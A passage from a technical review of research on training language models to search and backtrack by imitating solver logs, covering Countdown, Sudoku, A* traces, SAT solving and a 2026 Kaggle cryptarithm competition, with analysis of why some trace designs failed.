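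The model trained on logs did slightly worse than its solvers' average, but it also had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the tree. It didn't settle on any one solver's strategy. Gandhi and colleagues measured how much the positions it visited overlapped with each solver's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The highest overlap was 0.57, with a depth-first solver, and the lowest was 0.27.

They then tried two ways of training the model further on its own attempts. In the first, STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), the model attempts training problems, a program keeps 100,000 logs that reach the target, and the model trains on them. Three rounds added about five percentage points. The second, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches, added about six.

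The improved models also solved about 36% of 10,000 training problems on which the original solver had failed. Each log came from only one of the twelve solvers, though, so another might have succeeded. In a stricter test, the models solved about 4% of 10,000 problems that none of the twelve could solve, so they weren't just choosing among the solvers' searches.

### Why the budget matters

The 25.73% figure is for one attempt. Suppose the same model could make three independent attempts at each problem, and a program kept any that reached the target. The chance of at least one success would be

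1 − (1 − 0.2573)³ ≈ 0.59

This is higher than the 51.27% for search logs, and three solution paths are still much shorter than a typical log.

Real attempts aren't independent in this sense, because some puzzles are harder for the model than others, and it will probably fail again on a puzzle it has already failed. Suppose the model solves half of the puzzles 50% of the time and the other half 1.46% of the time. The average is still 25.73%, but three attempts solve only 46%. If the model always solved the same quarter of the puzzles and never solved the rest, further attempts would add nothing. Three attempts could therefore solve at most 59%, and the real figure could be above or below 51.27%.

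### The comparison at equal compute

Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training directly in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. For Countdown, they trained models with 17 million parameters on either depth-first logs or the solution paths cut out of those logs. The solution paths came only from the 285,000 problems the solver had solved, so both models saw the same number of solved puzzles. They also trained models with 38 million parameters on 2.8 million hard Sudoku puzzles, which start with about 20 of the 81 cells filled. At test time, the model trained on logs wrote one long search, and the model trained on solution paths made many separate attempts. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right.

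They estimated the cost of generating the text as

cost = N × L × (a × T + d × T(T + 1) / 2)

where N is the number of attempts, L the number of layers, T the number of tokens per attempt, d the width of the network and a a fixed cost per token. The last term is the cost of attention. In the Countdown model, a log of 4,096 tokens costs as much as about 23 solutions of 256 tokens, although it is only 16 times as long.

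| | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the search tree | 3 moves | 50 to 60 empty cells |
| Puzzles the solver solved | 57% | 97–98% |
| Better at equal compute | Separate attempts | Search in one text |
| Effect of a larger model on search | None | Improvement |

Separate attempts beat the single search at every budget in Countdown but lost to it at every budget in Sudoku. Each test used only 200 puzzles, but the pattern was the same for models of four sizes, from 3 to 144 million parameters.

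Qin and colleagues give two reasons why training on logs did worse in Countdown. One is that the model copied its solver's habits, tending to go through many dead ends on the same puzzles. The model trained on solution paths found most of its solutions within ten attempts, far fewer than the number of dead ends in the solver's logs. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because an attempt is a complete solution and a dead end may take only one more move. But the solver's success rate also seems to have limited the model's, which would explain why making the model larger didn't help. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies improved the model, though not enough to beat separate attempts.

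The other reason is that the logs contained steps the model didn't need to write. When Qin and colleagues left out the last step of each search, the model solved 124 of the 200 test puzzles instead of 102, about as many as it solved with separate attempts. Their table shows 19 puzzles that only the model trained on full logs solved, although they describe the 124 as including the 102 solved before.

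They think Sudoku favours search because its tree is much deeper. Depth could matter because a search can repeat a failed part without starting over. Suppose a puzzle has two parts and a model gets each part right a quarter of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 16 tries, while a search that notices each failure needs about four tries at each part, or eight in total. With five parts, complete attempts succeed once in 1,024 tries, while the search needs about 20 tries at single parts.

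To test the effect of depth, Qin and colleagues joined two Countdown puzzles. The player gets eight numbers and has to make the fifth from the first four, then reach the target with the last four. The advantage of separate attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. They also made Sudoku shallower by filling in ten more cells. The advantage of search then shrank for the larger model but showed no clear trend for the smaller one. These results support the explanation, but the solver's much higher success rate in Sudoku probably mattered too.

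Repeated attempts also need a way to recognise a correct answer. Qin and colleagues tried choosing the most common answer in Countdown instead of checking each one, and this did about as well as a single attempt.

### Does this carry over to larger models?

Results for large models conflict. These studies make a slightly different comparison, between a model that reads its earlier solutions before writing each new one and a model that writes all of them separately. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that separate solutions did better in competition mathematics and programming. It suggests three possible causes: the method for combining separate answers, the longer context when a model reads its earlier work, and less varied attempts once the model has seen a previous answer. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that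 reading earlier solutions worked better for several open models at matched compute.

The advantage of separate attempts also disappears when a task is one long chain of dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's open 12-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 on such tasks. A majority vote over many short answers helped only slightly, while a chain of thought with the same number of tokens helped much more. This fits the Sudoku result, although none of these three studies trained models on a solver's logs.

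### A* traces and Searchformer

If the way a solver searches limits the model, it makes sense to start with a better solver. A* is a classic search algorithm that always expands the position with the lowest sum of the cost to reach it and the estimated remaining cost. If the estimate is never too high, the first solution A* returns is the shortest.

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers from scratch on A* traces for mazes and Sokoban puzzles. Each line of a trace records that the solver has found a position or finished with it, followed by the position's coordinates, its cost from the start and its heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. The Countdown logs leave out the heuristic. In mazes with a deterministic solver, the models reproduced traces of thousands of tokens without error in more than 90% of test cases. Models trained on traces clearly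 beat models trained only on solutions when there were 100,000 training examples or fewer. The gap narrowed with much more data.

The researchers then had the model shorten its own traces, which they call bootstrapping:

1. They trained the model on A* runs that broke ties at random, so that it learned several valid searches for the same puzzle.
2. The model wrote 32 traces for each training puzzle.
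3. A program kept the shortest trace that ended in an optimal plan, if it was shorter than the original.
4. The model trained on the shortened set, and the researchers repeated the process twice.

The resulting model is called Searchformer. The table shows what percentage of 200 new Sokoban puzzles each model solved, and what percentage it solved with the shortest possible plan.

| Training text | Parameters | Solved | Shortest plan |
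|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 45 million | 90.3 | 86.8 |
| A* traces | 45 million | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| A* traces, then three rounds of shortening | 45 million | 95.5 | 93.7 |
| Solutions only | 175 million | 95.7 | 90.0 |
| A* traces | 175 million | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| Solutions only | 757 million | 96.5 | 92.2 |

On the puzzles it solved optimally, Searchformer's traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A*'s. So a model can improve on the search it imitated, at least when a program can check which of its traces work.

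The larger models trained only on solutions solved about as many Sokoban puzzles as the models trained on traces, with standard errors of up to 1.6 points. The main gain from traces was that a much smaller model could do as well. But the traces were 10 to 100 times as long as the solutions, and the comparison didn't equalise compute. Lehnert and colleagues warn that trace length may grow exponentially with the length of the plan, which would make the method very compute-intensive for harder puzzles.

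*ChainSearch* (2026) also starts with A*. It fine-tunes models on Countdown traces from a modified A* whose estimates draw on the strategies of human players. A marker shows each return to an earlier position. The traces are meant to show useful search behaviour rather than to be as short as possible.

### Adding the solution to a failed search

Solution paths can also help a model that already knows how to search. Moon and colleagues took a Countdown model trained on search logs and gave it the first correct move, and it solved 73% of the training problems. With the first two correct moves, it solved 92%. The resulting logs would otherwise make good training text, but the model would rarely have written such a confident opening itself, and Moon and colleagues worried that training on these logs would damage its ability to search.

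Their method, guided stream of search, puts the correct moves inside the model's own failed attempts:

1. The model searches for a solution and fails.
2. A program finds the last correct position that the model reached and picks one of the moves it tried from there.
3. The program replaces that move with the correct one and deletes everything after it.
4. The model continues from the new position. If it fails again, the program inserts the next correct move in the same way.

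The model then trains on the logs that reach the target. These logs contain real wrong turns followed by the correct move, so they look like a successful search.

After this training and a round of reinforcement learning, the model solved 75% of problems with familiar targets and 73% with new ones. Reinforcement learning alone reached 65% and 66%. When Moon and colleagues instead gave the model a small reward for reaching each correct intermediate position, the score rose by less than a point. The correct moves helped much more as training text than as a reward. Both methods need a known solution for each training problem, which is easy in Countdown because a generator can build each problem from its solution.

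A trace can also summarise a failed branch. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), models train on examples that continue a valid branch, end a branch that has broken a rule, or resume from an earlier position after a short summary of the failure. Training begins close to the solution and gradually moves back to the start of the puzzle, so the models have to search further each time.

### Errors followed by a correction

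Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used much smaller failures. They generated school-style word problems in which each quantity, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, depends on others. The typical mistake is to start calculating a quantity before its inputs are known. The researchers inserted such false starts into correct solutions, each followed by a marker that means "go back". At the highest rate they tested, each step had a 50% chance of a false start, and each false start had a 50% chance of being followed by another, so solutions had as many false starts as correct steps on average.

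They pretrained some models on this text and others on the same number of tokens of error-free text, which covered more problems. The training problems had up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, in one version of the task, accuracy was 78% with error-free text and 94% with the text containing errors. The models learned from the errors without special treatment, and excluding the false starts from the training loss made little difference.

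The models also rarely made the kinds of errors they had seen in training. With a 20% error rate in training, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues explain this with an example in which the text continues half the time with one of two correct steps and half the time with one of eight errors. Each correct step then has a probability of 25%, and each error about 6%. A model that picks the most probable continuation will write a correct step, even though it has seen as many errors as correct steps.

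This may explain why the errors in Ye and colleagues' training data did no harm, while models learned bad habits from the Countdown logs. The errors were random, so no particular error was likely. But a depth-first solver visits its dead ends in a fixed order, so the most probable next line in a log is often the next dead end.

Detecting errors did little to help a model trained only on correct solutions fix them. A simple classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a quantity was ready to calculate, and it was right 99% of the time. But having the model rewrite the steps that the classifier flagged raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%.

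The timing of training on errors also made a big difference. Ye and colleagues pretrained a model on correct solutions, then fine-tuned a small set of added weights on text with errors. It did worse than a model pretrained on text with errors. Fine-tuning all the weights worked, but needed as much data as pretraining. Patel also trained only a small set of added weights on solver text, which might be part of the reason the cryptarithm model learned so little. But that model started out much larger and with general pretraining, so the two cases may not be comparable.

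Real errors are harder to collect than artificial ones, so Ye and colleagues also tried inserting a later step of the solution as a false start, which requires no understanding of the problem. This worked almost as well.

### Keeping only the decisions that survived

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boolean Satisfiability via Imitation Learning*, remove the failures. They record a run of MiniSAT, a solver that learns clauses from conflicts. Wherever the solver backtracks, they delete the decisions it undid and everything that followed from them. In the three-variable formula from the last section, guessing that variable 1 is true leads to a conflict, so only "−1, 2, −3" remains.

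Replaying these surviving decisions on the same formula takes only about 4% of the original deductions and causes almost no conflicts. Deductions take up almost 90% of MiniSAT's running time, so a model that could predict these decisions for a new formula would save most of the solver's work.

The trained model, ImitSAT, didn't get close to this. Zhang and colleagues let it suggest the next decision three or five times per formula and left everything else to the solver. On random formulas with 5 to 100 variables, the typical number of deductions fell to between 66% and 83% of MiniSAT's, depending on formula size. The model reduced deductions by at least 1% in 56% to 69% of cases. It also transferred to several structured families of formulas that weren't in its training data.

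Training without failures works well for ImitSAT because when it suggests a bad decision, the solver discovers the conflict and backtracks. A model that has to write the whole search itself has no solver to correct its mistakes.

### A* as a teacher for small language models

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) applied A* to proofs in ordinary language, using Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Because a proof step can combine several facts, they used a version of A* that handles such combinations. Each line of their traces states a new fact along with the facts and the rule that lead to it, so the whole proof can be checked. An answer counts only if every step the proof needs is correct.

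They fine-tuned the models on traces from three kinds of search:

- Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses no estimate of the remaining distance
- A* with a rough estimate based on which facts the rules connect
- A* with the true remaining distance

The true distance lets A* avoid most useless steps, so these traces come close to solution paths. On ProofWriter, whose problems have a small search space, both kinds of A* traces produced more accurate models than Dijkstra traces did. On a second dataset with longer proofs and more branches, models trained on Dijkstra traces solved the most new problems. Models trained with the true distance solved far fewer, though they solved those efficiently. A trace that goes almost straight to the goal doesn't show how to search for it, and on larger problems a model can't easily work that out for itself. The second dataset had only 2,000 training examples, and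 Opedal and colleagues expect more data to improve the results for the true distance.

They then used reinforcement learning with several rewards. One gave 1 point for any correct proof. Another also measured efficiency. If x is the sum of the A* scores of all the facts that the model used, and x* is the same sum for the solver's own trace, the reward for a correct proof is

R = 2^(1 − x/x*)

A proof as efficient as the solver's earns 1, and a proof with twice the score earns 0.5. On ProofWriter, rewarding only correctness produced the most accurate models, and rewarding efficiency produced shorter searches. The 3-billion-parameter model's best accuracy was 93.5%, up from almost zero before any training. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given only worked examples in its prompt, reached 79.6%.

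On the harder dataset, reinforcement learning didn't always help. The most accurate 3-billion-parameter model there was the one that had only imitated traces.

### What reinforcement learning changes

A model trained by imitation learns to copy the solver's choices, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can make it less dependent on them. When Qin and colleagues continued training their Countdown model this way, it stopped copying the solver's dead ends and began searching in its own way. It solved nearly 70% of test puzzles, compared with the solver's 57%. The improvement came from practice, without any new training puzzles.

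The same training had a different effect on the model that had learned only solution paths. Its success rate on a single attempt rose to just over 40%, higher than any of the hand-written search strategies could achieve with such a short text. But it could already solve the same puzzles within 64 attempts before this training. Its answers also became less varied, so it got worse at finding other solutions and further attempts stopped helping.

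These results suggest that search logs are most useful as a starting point. Moon and colleagues found that extra rounds of STaR before reinforcement learning added nothing, because both methods use only the model's own successes. Guided logs helped because they contained solutions the model hadn't found.

Language models can also develop search-like behaviour without solver logs to copy, through reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Opedal and colleagues describe this as the dominant way to train language models to reason. Even a model that reasons in hidden states, without writing steps, can revise its answer. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that one such model settled on an answer and later switched to another in 32% of cases. Accuracy was higher in these cases than in the rest, although only about half of the switches led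 to the correct answer.

There is little public evidence that the leading reasoning models of 2026 learned to search from solver logs. Larger models such as Meta's CWM have trained on records of running programs, but most work on search logs still uses small models and puzzles. In outcome-based training, a solver can still generate problems and check answers, but it no longer determines the order in which the model searches.

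## Copying the form of a step without its logic

Small transformers have learned to search in Countdown and in SAT problems by imitating solvers' logs. Patel tried to teach a much larger model the same kind of skill, but the attempt failed on the puzzles that needed the most search. Patel concludes that fine-tuning on a search teaches a model what the steps look like but not how to decide them. The failure is well documented, but this explanation is more open to dispute, partly because another team in the same competition trained an adapter that backtracked successfully on a different puzzle.

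### Nine puzzle families and one adapter

The puzzles come from the NVIDIA Nemotron Model Reasoning Challenge, a 2026 Kaggle competition. A program generates the puzzles in each of the nine families, and the same programs produced the 9,500 public problems and the hidden test. Accuracy on public problems held back from training therefore predicts the test score well.

Competitors couldn't run a solver during the test. They submitted only an adapter, which adds a matrix of rank 32 or less to each large weight matrix of a fixed model. The model, Nemotron-3-Nano, uses about 3.5 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It always picked the most probable next token and had to finish within 7,680 tokens.

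Patel trained adapters on solver traces for newly generated puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the rows marked "new operator", the question contains an operator symbol that the examples don't explain, so even the solver has to guess.

| Puzzle family | Model before training | Solver | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman numerals | 95.9 | 100 | about 100 |
| Unit conversion | 74.5 | 100 | about 100 |
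| Falling objects | 58.5 | 100 | about 100 |
| Word cipher | 30.6 | 100 | about 99 |
| Bit puzzles | 8.0 | 98.9 | 67.8 |
| Equations, known operator | 28.7 | 95.1 | 83 |
| Equations, new operator | 3.7 | 20.6 | 18 |
| Cryptarithms, known operator | 0.3 | 71 | 1–7 |
| Cryptarithms, new operator | 0 | 59 | 2 |

The first four families need little more than a lookup or a short calculation. The word cipher also involves matching partly decoded words against a list of possible words, but a model can memorise the list because it has only 77 entries.

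### Eleven designs for the same search

In a cryptarithm, 12 × 34 = 408 might appear as KM ? PR = RST, where the question mark stands for multiplication. The model sees several such equations and has to complete a new one. It is not told which digit each letter stands for or which operation each operator symbol stands for. The solver considers about 30 operations, including remainders and greatest common divisors. In some puzzles, the digits of each number are also reversed.

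The key is random, so the only way to find it is to search for an assignment of digits that satisfies all the equations. Patel's solver tries digits for the most widely shared symbols first, rejects assignments that give a wrong last digit, and backtracks.

Patel tried eleven designs for writing this search as text. Some built up a table of symbols, some numbered the attempts, and some restated the evidence for each elimination. Every design that reached testing solved between 1% and 7% of the puzzles. The share of answers that ran out of tokens ranged from 1% to 87%, but accuracy did not vary with it.

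Outcome-based reinforcement learning didn't help either. It worked on an easy version where the operation only joins the digits, but on real puzzles the average reward was at most 0.004, so there were almost no successes to reinforce.

Other base models did no better. Three models with 3 to 21 billion parameters scored 1% to 4% after training on the same text. Without fine-tuning, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 solved one puzzle in 20, and a Nemotron model with 120 billion parameters ran out of tokens on all 20. Both models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so these two results are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

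### Verdicts that don't follow from the evidence

To see what went wrong, Patel checked 7,566 lines from 100 of the trained model's answers. The most revealing were eliminations, in which the model tests a candidate and writes a verdict. For example, the model might test whether an operator means multiplication when the second number and the result both end in 4. It then needs a possible last digit for the first number.

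| Kind of verdict | Text |
|---|---|
| Follows from the evidence | The result must end in 4. 6 × 4 ends in 4. This matches, so keep 6. |
| Detached from the evidence | 3 × 4 ends in 2, 5 × 4 ends in 0, 6 × 4 ends in 4, 7 × 4 ends in 8. None matches, so drop multiplication. |

The second text shortens a line that a trained model wrote. All the multiplications are correct, and one gives the required digit, but the model still rejects the right operation.

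Copying the form of a step without its logic was a common error. Across four types of elimination line, the arithmetic was correct in 97% to 100% of lines, but the verdict was correct in only 16% to 57%. In the most common type, which had 390 lines, the arithmetic was always correct and the verdict was correct 34.9% of the time. The first false line typically appeared around the 552nd token, long before the limit.

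Patel blames teacher forcing. During training, the phrase "none matches, so drop" always follows a list in which nothing matches, so the model can learn to write the phrase after any list of that shape without comparing the numbers. The solver may have encouraged this if its lists stop at the first match, because then only lists without a match run to the end, and the model can predict the verdict from the list's length. When the model generates its own trace, it continues past a match and writes the usual ending.

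The problem didn't show up in the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text. The loss fell almost to zero in the cryptarithm runs, while accuracy on new puzzles never rose above 7%.

### Loops and a format the model never used

In designs that had the model write out the backtracking search step by step, 64% to 72% of answers reached the token limit, often because the model kept repeating earlier steps. In one round, 69% of answers repeated an identical attempt, since the text contained no usable record of what the model had already tried. When the format forced the search to stop, the model guessed, and one of its 31 guesses was right.

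For other puzzles, Patel wrote traces that began with words such as "Bit" or "Group", whereas the model usually begins its reasoning with "I". After training, the model predicted 92% to 95% of the new format correctly under teacher forcing, but it never used the format when generating freely. The gap at the first token was 15 to 16 nats. If this is a difference in log-probability, the model gave its usual opening several million times the probability of the new one.

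One wrong token in a trace of a few hundred barely changes the average, so the model scored high under teacher forcing despite the failure. Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph task had the same problem. Patel advises writing traces in the model's usual style. Supplying the first few words of the new format might also work, and would show whether the model had learned the rest.

### Three changes that raised the score

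Patel added the key, which gives the digit each symbol stands for, to the prompt and fine-tuned the model on this easier version. The model solved 24 of 42 puzzles (57%), compared with 3% without the key. With half the key, it solved only two of 42. Patel takes this as proof that a puzzle must be solvable without search before a model can learn it from text. The full key also removes the ambiguity in some puzzles and shortens the solution, so the test shows that finding the key is the hard part, but not why the model can't find it. The result with half the key is more informative because five unknown digits allow only 120 assignments, so a very large search space can't be the whole explanation.

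**Training on the model's own successes.** In the bit puzzles, a hidden rule turns one string of eight bits into another, using up to three shifted copies of the input. Training on traces that Patel wrote by hand gave about 5% accuracy, no better than the untrained model. Patel thinks the traces failed because they stated the rule without showing the search for it. Patel then used STaR to train the model on its own successful attempts. Starting from a version that already solved 52.6% of the puzzles, two rounds raised accuracy to 67.8%, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 18.6% to 0.2%. Accuracy reached 88% on rules with one copy, but only 50% on rules with three.

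According to Patel, this worked because the model had actually carried out the searches in its own traces. These traces also have the advantage of being short enough to finish and in the model's usual style. But the checker tests only the final answer, so they can contain bad steps too.

The winning team, which had its model memorise part of the search, reached 92% overall, while Patel's best adapters scored about 85%. A naive search for a cryptarithm with three operators has to cover about 50 billion combinations. The team noticed that many of the equations share a pattern of repeated symbols. For example, 12 × 34 = 408 has the pattern ABCDDEF, because the 4 appears twice in a row. The team calculated in advance which digits and operations fit each of 4,205 patterns and trained the model to memorise the list. During the test, the model recalled the candidates for each equation, started with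 the equation that had the fewest, and checked its candidates against the other equations.

In *Lessons From the Leaderboard* (2026), NVIDIA, which hosted the competition, reports that the teams in second and third place also separated what the model should memorise from what it should work out. The winners' traces still contain a short depth-first search over the remembered candidates, so Patel's conclusion that models can learn memorisation and checking from text, but not search, is too strong.

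### Is there anything to imitate?

Patel's central argument is that cryptarithms have no honest left-to-right derivation that a model could copy. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tuning can teach a model to write a line only if the line follows from the text before it.
2. The key is random, so a symbol on its own gives no information about its digit.
3. Deduction without guessing almost never finds the key.
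4. The only other method is backtracking search, which a left-to-right text can't represent without a record of the search so far.
5. So there is no honest derivation to imitate, and fine-tuning can teach only the look of one.

The second and third steps have good support. Patel found that the statistical link between symbols and digits was no stronger than in shuffled data. When a program used only the deductions that the model can make reliably, it finished one puzzle in 659.

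In the first step, a guess also counts as a legal line if the text marks it as a guess, as the letter D did in the SAT traces.

The argument fails at its fourth step. A search log is written left to right, and it can contain the record that Patel says is missing. Leyan Pan and colleagues' SAT traces contained it, and small transformers learned to write them. Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that some transformer can write out any such computation if it has enough tokens.

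*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) cites a related 2023 result by Malach. If a text is the trace of an efficient deterministic algorithm, one rule predicts every next token, and a learner that can find this rule can reproduce the trace. Patel's solver is deterministic but may not be efficient enough. It collects up to 3,000 consistent assignments before it chooses an answer. At one token per digit, writing down 3,000 assignments of ten digits takes 30,000 tokens, about four times the limit.

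The argument therefore supports only the claim that, for many cryptarithms, a full trace of this solver wouldn't fit in 7,680 tokens, which doesn't establish that models can't learn backtracking from text.

### A backtracking trace that worked

*Teaching LLMs String Matching, Backtracking, and Error Recovery* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the same competition under the same rules. The team trained an adapter on written backtracking searches for the bit puzzles. The resulting model solved 96.1% of the 1,602 public bit puzzles, close to the 98.6% their solver reached.

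The first step was to make the search smaller. Each output bit can depend on 22 features of the input: the bit in the same position and the bits that various shifts and rotations would move there. The solver compares cases where the output is 0 with similar cases where it is 1. The rule must use at least one of the features that differ between two such cases, so if only one differs, the rule must use that one. The solver then looks for a small set of features that explains every difference, trying the most frequent features first.

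Once the solver has a complete set of features, it writes a table of their values and the outputs. If two rows have the same feature values but different outputs, the set is wrong and the solver backtracks. At each step, the trace also lists the chosen features and the differences they don't yet explain.

This format avoids several of the problems in Patel's study. The current state is always in the text, a contradiction appears as two conflicting rows in a short table, and each bit is a separate token. The answers averaged about 5,000 tokens. The bit-puzzle traces in Patel's main synthetic data had a median of 221 tokens, which is far too short to show much of a search.

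The model solved most puzzles without backtracking, so much of its success came from the order of its guesses. It backtracked at least once on 279 puzzles and more than five times on 83. It made 62 errors in total, so even if all of them were on puzzles where it backtracked, it solved more than three quarters of the 279.

Agnihotri and colleagues excluded the contradiction tables from the training loss, as if an outside program would supply them. The competition accepted only an adapter, so the model presumably wrote the tables itself at test time, but the researchers don't explain how it learned to. If a program supplied the tables in their own evaluation, the score would overstate what the model can do alone.

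The result contradicts Patel's broader claim that only a model's own searches transfer. It doesn't show that the same method would work for cryptarithms, which need arithmetic and have a much larger search space.

### Other explanations for the cryptarithm result

The loops fit the missing-state explanation well, because a model can't avoid repeating an attempt that it has no record of. Missing state can't explain the wrong verdicts, since the matching digit was often on the same line as the verdict.

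Patel's adapter had about 880 million trainable weights, more than five times as many as the largest of Pan and colleagues' SAT models. Agnihotri and colleagues also worked within the rank limit, so the limit doesn't prevent a model from learning to backtrack. But the limit could make a new procedure harder to learn when it conflicts with what the model already does.

Accuracy stayed low even in designs where almost every answer finished within the token limit, so running out of tokens wasn't the immediate cause. But the limit was too small to write out a long search in full, and the winners had to memorise part of the search to get around it.

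The most serious gap in Patel's experiments is the small amount of training data. Each cryptarithm run used between about 700 and 3,700 examples and took 6 to 21 minutes. Pan and colleagues used 500,000 traces, as did Gandhi and colleagues for Countdown. Checking whether a required digit appears in a short list is easy for a transformer. But a few thousand traces may not have been enough to make the model depend on the list instead of the usual wording, especially since it could predict the training text almost perfectly without using the list. The tests on other base models don't rule this out because they used the same text.

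Patel, the sole author, designed the traces, wrote the solvers and carried out the audit, and trained each version only once. Some tests had only 20 or 42 puzzles. But the low scores aren't in doubt. Patel also tested another competitor's adapter on all the public problems, and it solved 8.4% of the cryptarithms with a known operator. The median overall score among 4,355 teams was 85%, the same as Patel's.

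Patel's study is therefore strong evidence that these traces failed with this amount of training, but much weaker evidence that every search trace would fail.

### Graph search with unlimited data

Lack of data can't explain every failure to learn search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on a continuous supply of new examples. Each example listed one-way connections between points and specified a start and a goal. The model had to name the next point on a path to the goal.

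Performance depended heavily on the training examples. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly when it had to search further. The researchers then built a training set in which every search distance was equally common and obvious shortcuts were blocked. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these graphs, with up to 41 points each, was almost perfect.

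An analysis of the network's activations suggested that it did this by storing, for every point, a set of other points reachable from there. Each layer merges these sets, so if point 1 leads to point 3 and point 3 leads to point 5, the set for point 1 comes to include point 5. In the best case, the distance covered doubles with every layer.

As graph size increased, the share of eight-layer models that learned the task fell towards zero, with 14 random initializations for each size. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger models didn't learn more reliably.

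Saparov and colleagues also let models search step by step, in two ways:

- For depth-first search, the model received the graph and the list of points visited so far, and had to predict the next one. Three layers were enough at every size the researchers tried, but training took longer on larger graphs. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation in total.
- For selection-inference, the model first picked a visited point with an unexplored neighbour and then named the neighbour. It did well at picking the point but badly at naming the neighbour in large graphs.

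The researchers conclude that writing out the steps doesn't solve the problem, but their depth-first results are more encouraging, since the models learned the task at all tested sizes. The format was also demanding, because the model had to work out at every step which connections were still unexplored. Phua and colleagues made learning easier by restating this kind of information. However, the models always continued from a correct list, so the test doesn't measure how they would handle their own mistakes.

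A later theoretical result is another reason not to generalise from the failures. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two layers are enough for efficient depth-first search on graphs, while a single-layer network must be much larger. Each additional layer doubles how far the model can look ahead before a move. The paper also proves that training on written traces can find such a solution, but only if the first layer is fixed in advance and the training examples follow a specially balanced order.

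### Learning from the model's own dead ends

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a different way to train a model to backtrack. They assume the training data contain only solution paths, as textbooks usually do, and prove that ordinary fine-tuning on them can fail.

In one example, the input is a random string of bits. The first step of the solution depends on half of those bits, whose positions the model has to discover, and gradient descent would need an exponential number of steps to learn it. Each later step only combines the previous result with one more bit, which is easy. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts the final answer almost perfectly because the text always supplies the right first step. In free running, it gets the first step wrong about half the time, and the error carries through to the answer.

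In the Diligent Learner method, the model writes labeled steps. It can also declare the problem solved or name an earlier step to return to. After a return, the model continues with only the path up to that step in its context, without the failed branch. This is similar to the state-only training that worked for Phua and colleagues.

The training starts at the end of each solution and works backwards:

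1. The model sees a correct solution without its last step and tries several ways to finish it.
2. Successful attempts become examples of finishing, and failed attempts become examples of backtracking.
3. The model trains on these examples.
4. The process repeats with one more step removed, and the model uses what it has already learned to complete the rest.

A cap on the number of branches keeps the searches from growing exponentially. The examples also contain the model's own mistakes, which a solver's log may not include.

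The guarantee depends on two assumptions. From any correct partial solution, the model must be able to learn to write a correct next step with at least some fixed probability γ. After going far enough down a wrong path, it must also be able to learn to recognise this and return to the last correct step. If solutions have fewer than T steps, the model may need up to

B = log(T/δ) / γ

attempts at each step, rounded up, and succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − 4δ. With γ = 0.25, T = 20 and δ = 0.05, this gives 24 attempts per step, at most 437 backtracks and a success rate of at least 80%. Without backtracking, a ten-step solution with the same γ would succeed only about once in a million attempts.

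The proof, however, allows the model to fail either condition with a probability of at most γδ/(2T), which is about 0.03% in this example. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that the model can safely backtrack too short a distance more often, because it can backtrack again. Backtracking too far must remain rare because it discards correct work.

For cryptarithms, the second assumption is harder to satisfy. A model can often guess a digit correctly, but Patel's models were bad at recognising when a candidate had failed or succeeded. Training on their own dead ends might teach them this, and STaR's gains on bit puzzles are somewhat encouraging. But the theorem assumes that the skill is learnable, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua haven't yet tested their method on large models.

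## Whether the model runs the algorithm its text describes

In Patel's cryptarithm traces, it was easy to see that the text didn't match the algorithm, because a line could contain the matching digit and still reject the candidate. Most cases are harder to judge. "The model runs the algorithm" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

### Four senses of imitation

| Sense | Test | A case that passes this test and fails the next |
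|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Compare the model's answers with the solver's on new inputs | Transformers that solved mazes after writing out the search of a different maze |
| Valid steps | Replay each written step in a program that knows the rules | Maze models that wrote a legal search and then gave a route other than the one it found |
| Answers that depend on the steps | Change a step and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm requires | An addition model that lost a digit when copying long numbers, then correctly added what it had written |
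| Correct behaviour on larger inputs | Repeat the other tests on inputs larger than any in training | – |

In the third test, the tester overwrites one state with a different state s′ and lets the model continue. If f is the algorithm's transition function, a model that uses its written steps should continue with f(s′), then f(f(s′)), and end with the answer for s′. In the Euclid trace for 48 and 18, changing (18, 12) to (18, 11) should change the answer from 6 to 1. A model that still answers 6 must have got it from somewhere else, most likely the original problem at the start of the text.

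A model that has learned to check its work might also answer 6, by going back to the problem and correcting the line. The test is therefore easiest to interpret for models trained only on correct runs. Yu and colleagues used a cruder version, cutting the reasoning short, which shows whether the text as a whole matters but not whether each step does.

The addition model in the table learned from three-digit scratchpads. Its answer seems to depend on its steps, although nobody overwrote a step to confirm this. It still failed on longer numbers, as the SAT models did on formulas with more variables.

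### Mazes with another maze's search attached

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025, final version 2026), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues applied the first two tests to transformers that had learned from A* traces. They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. The traces use the Searchformer format, with a "create" line when A* finds a cell and a "close" line when it has finished with one.

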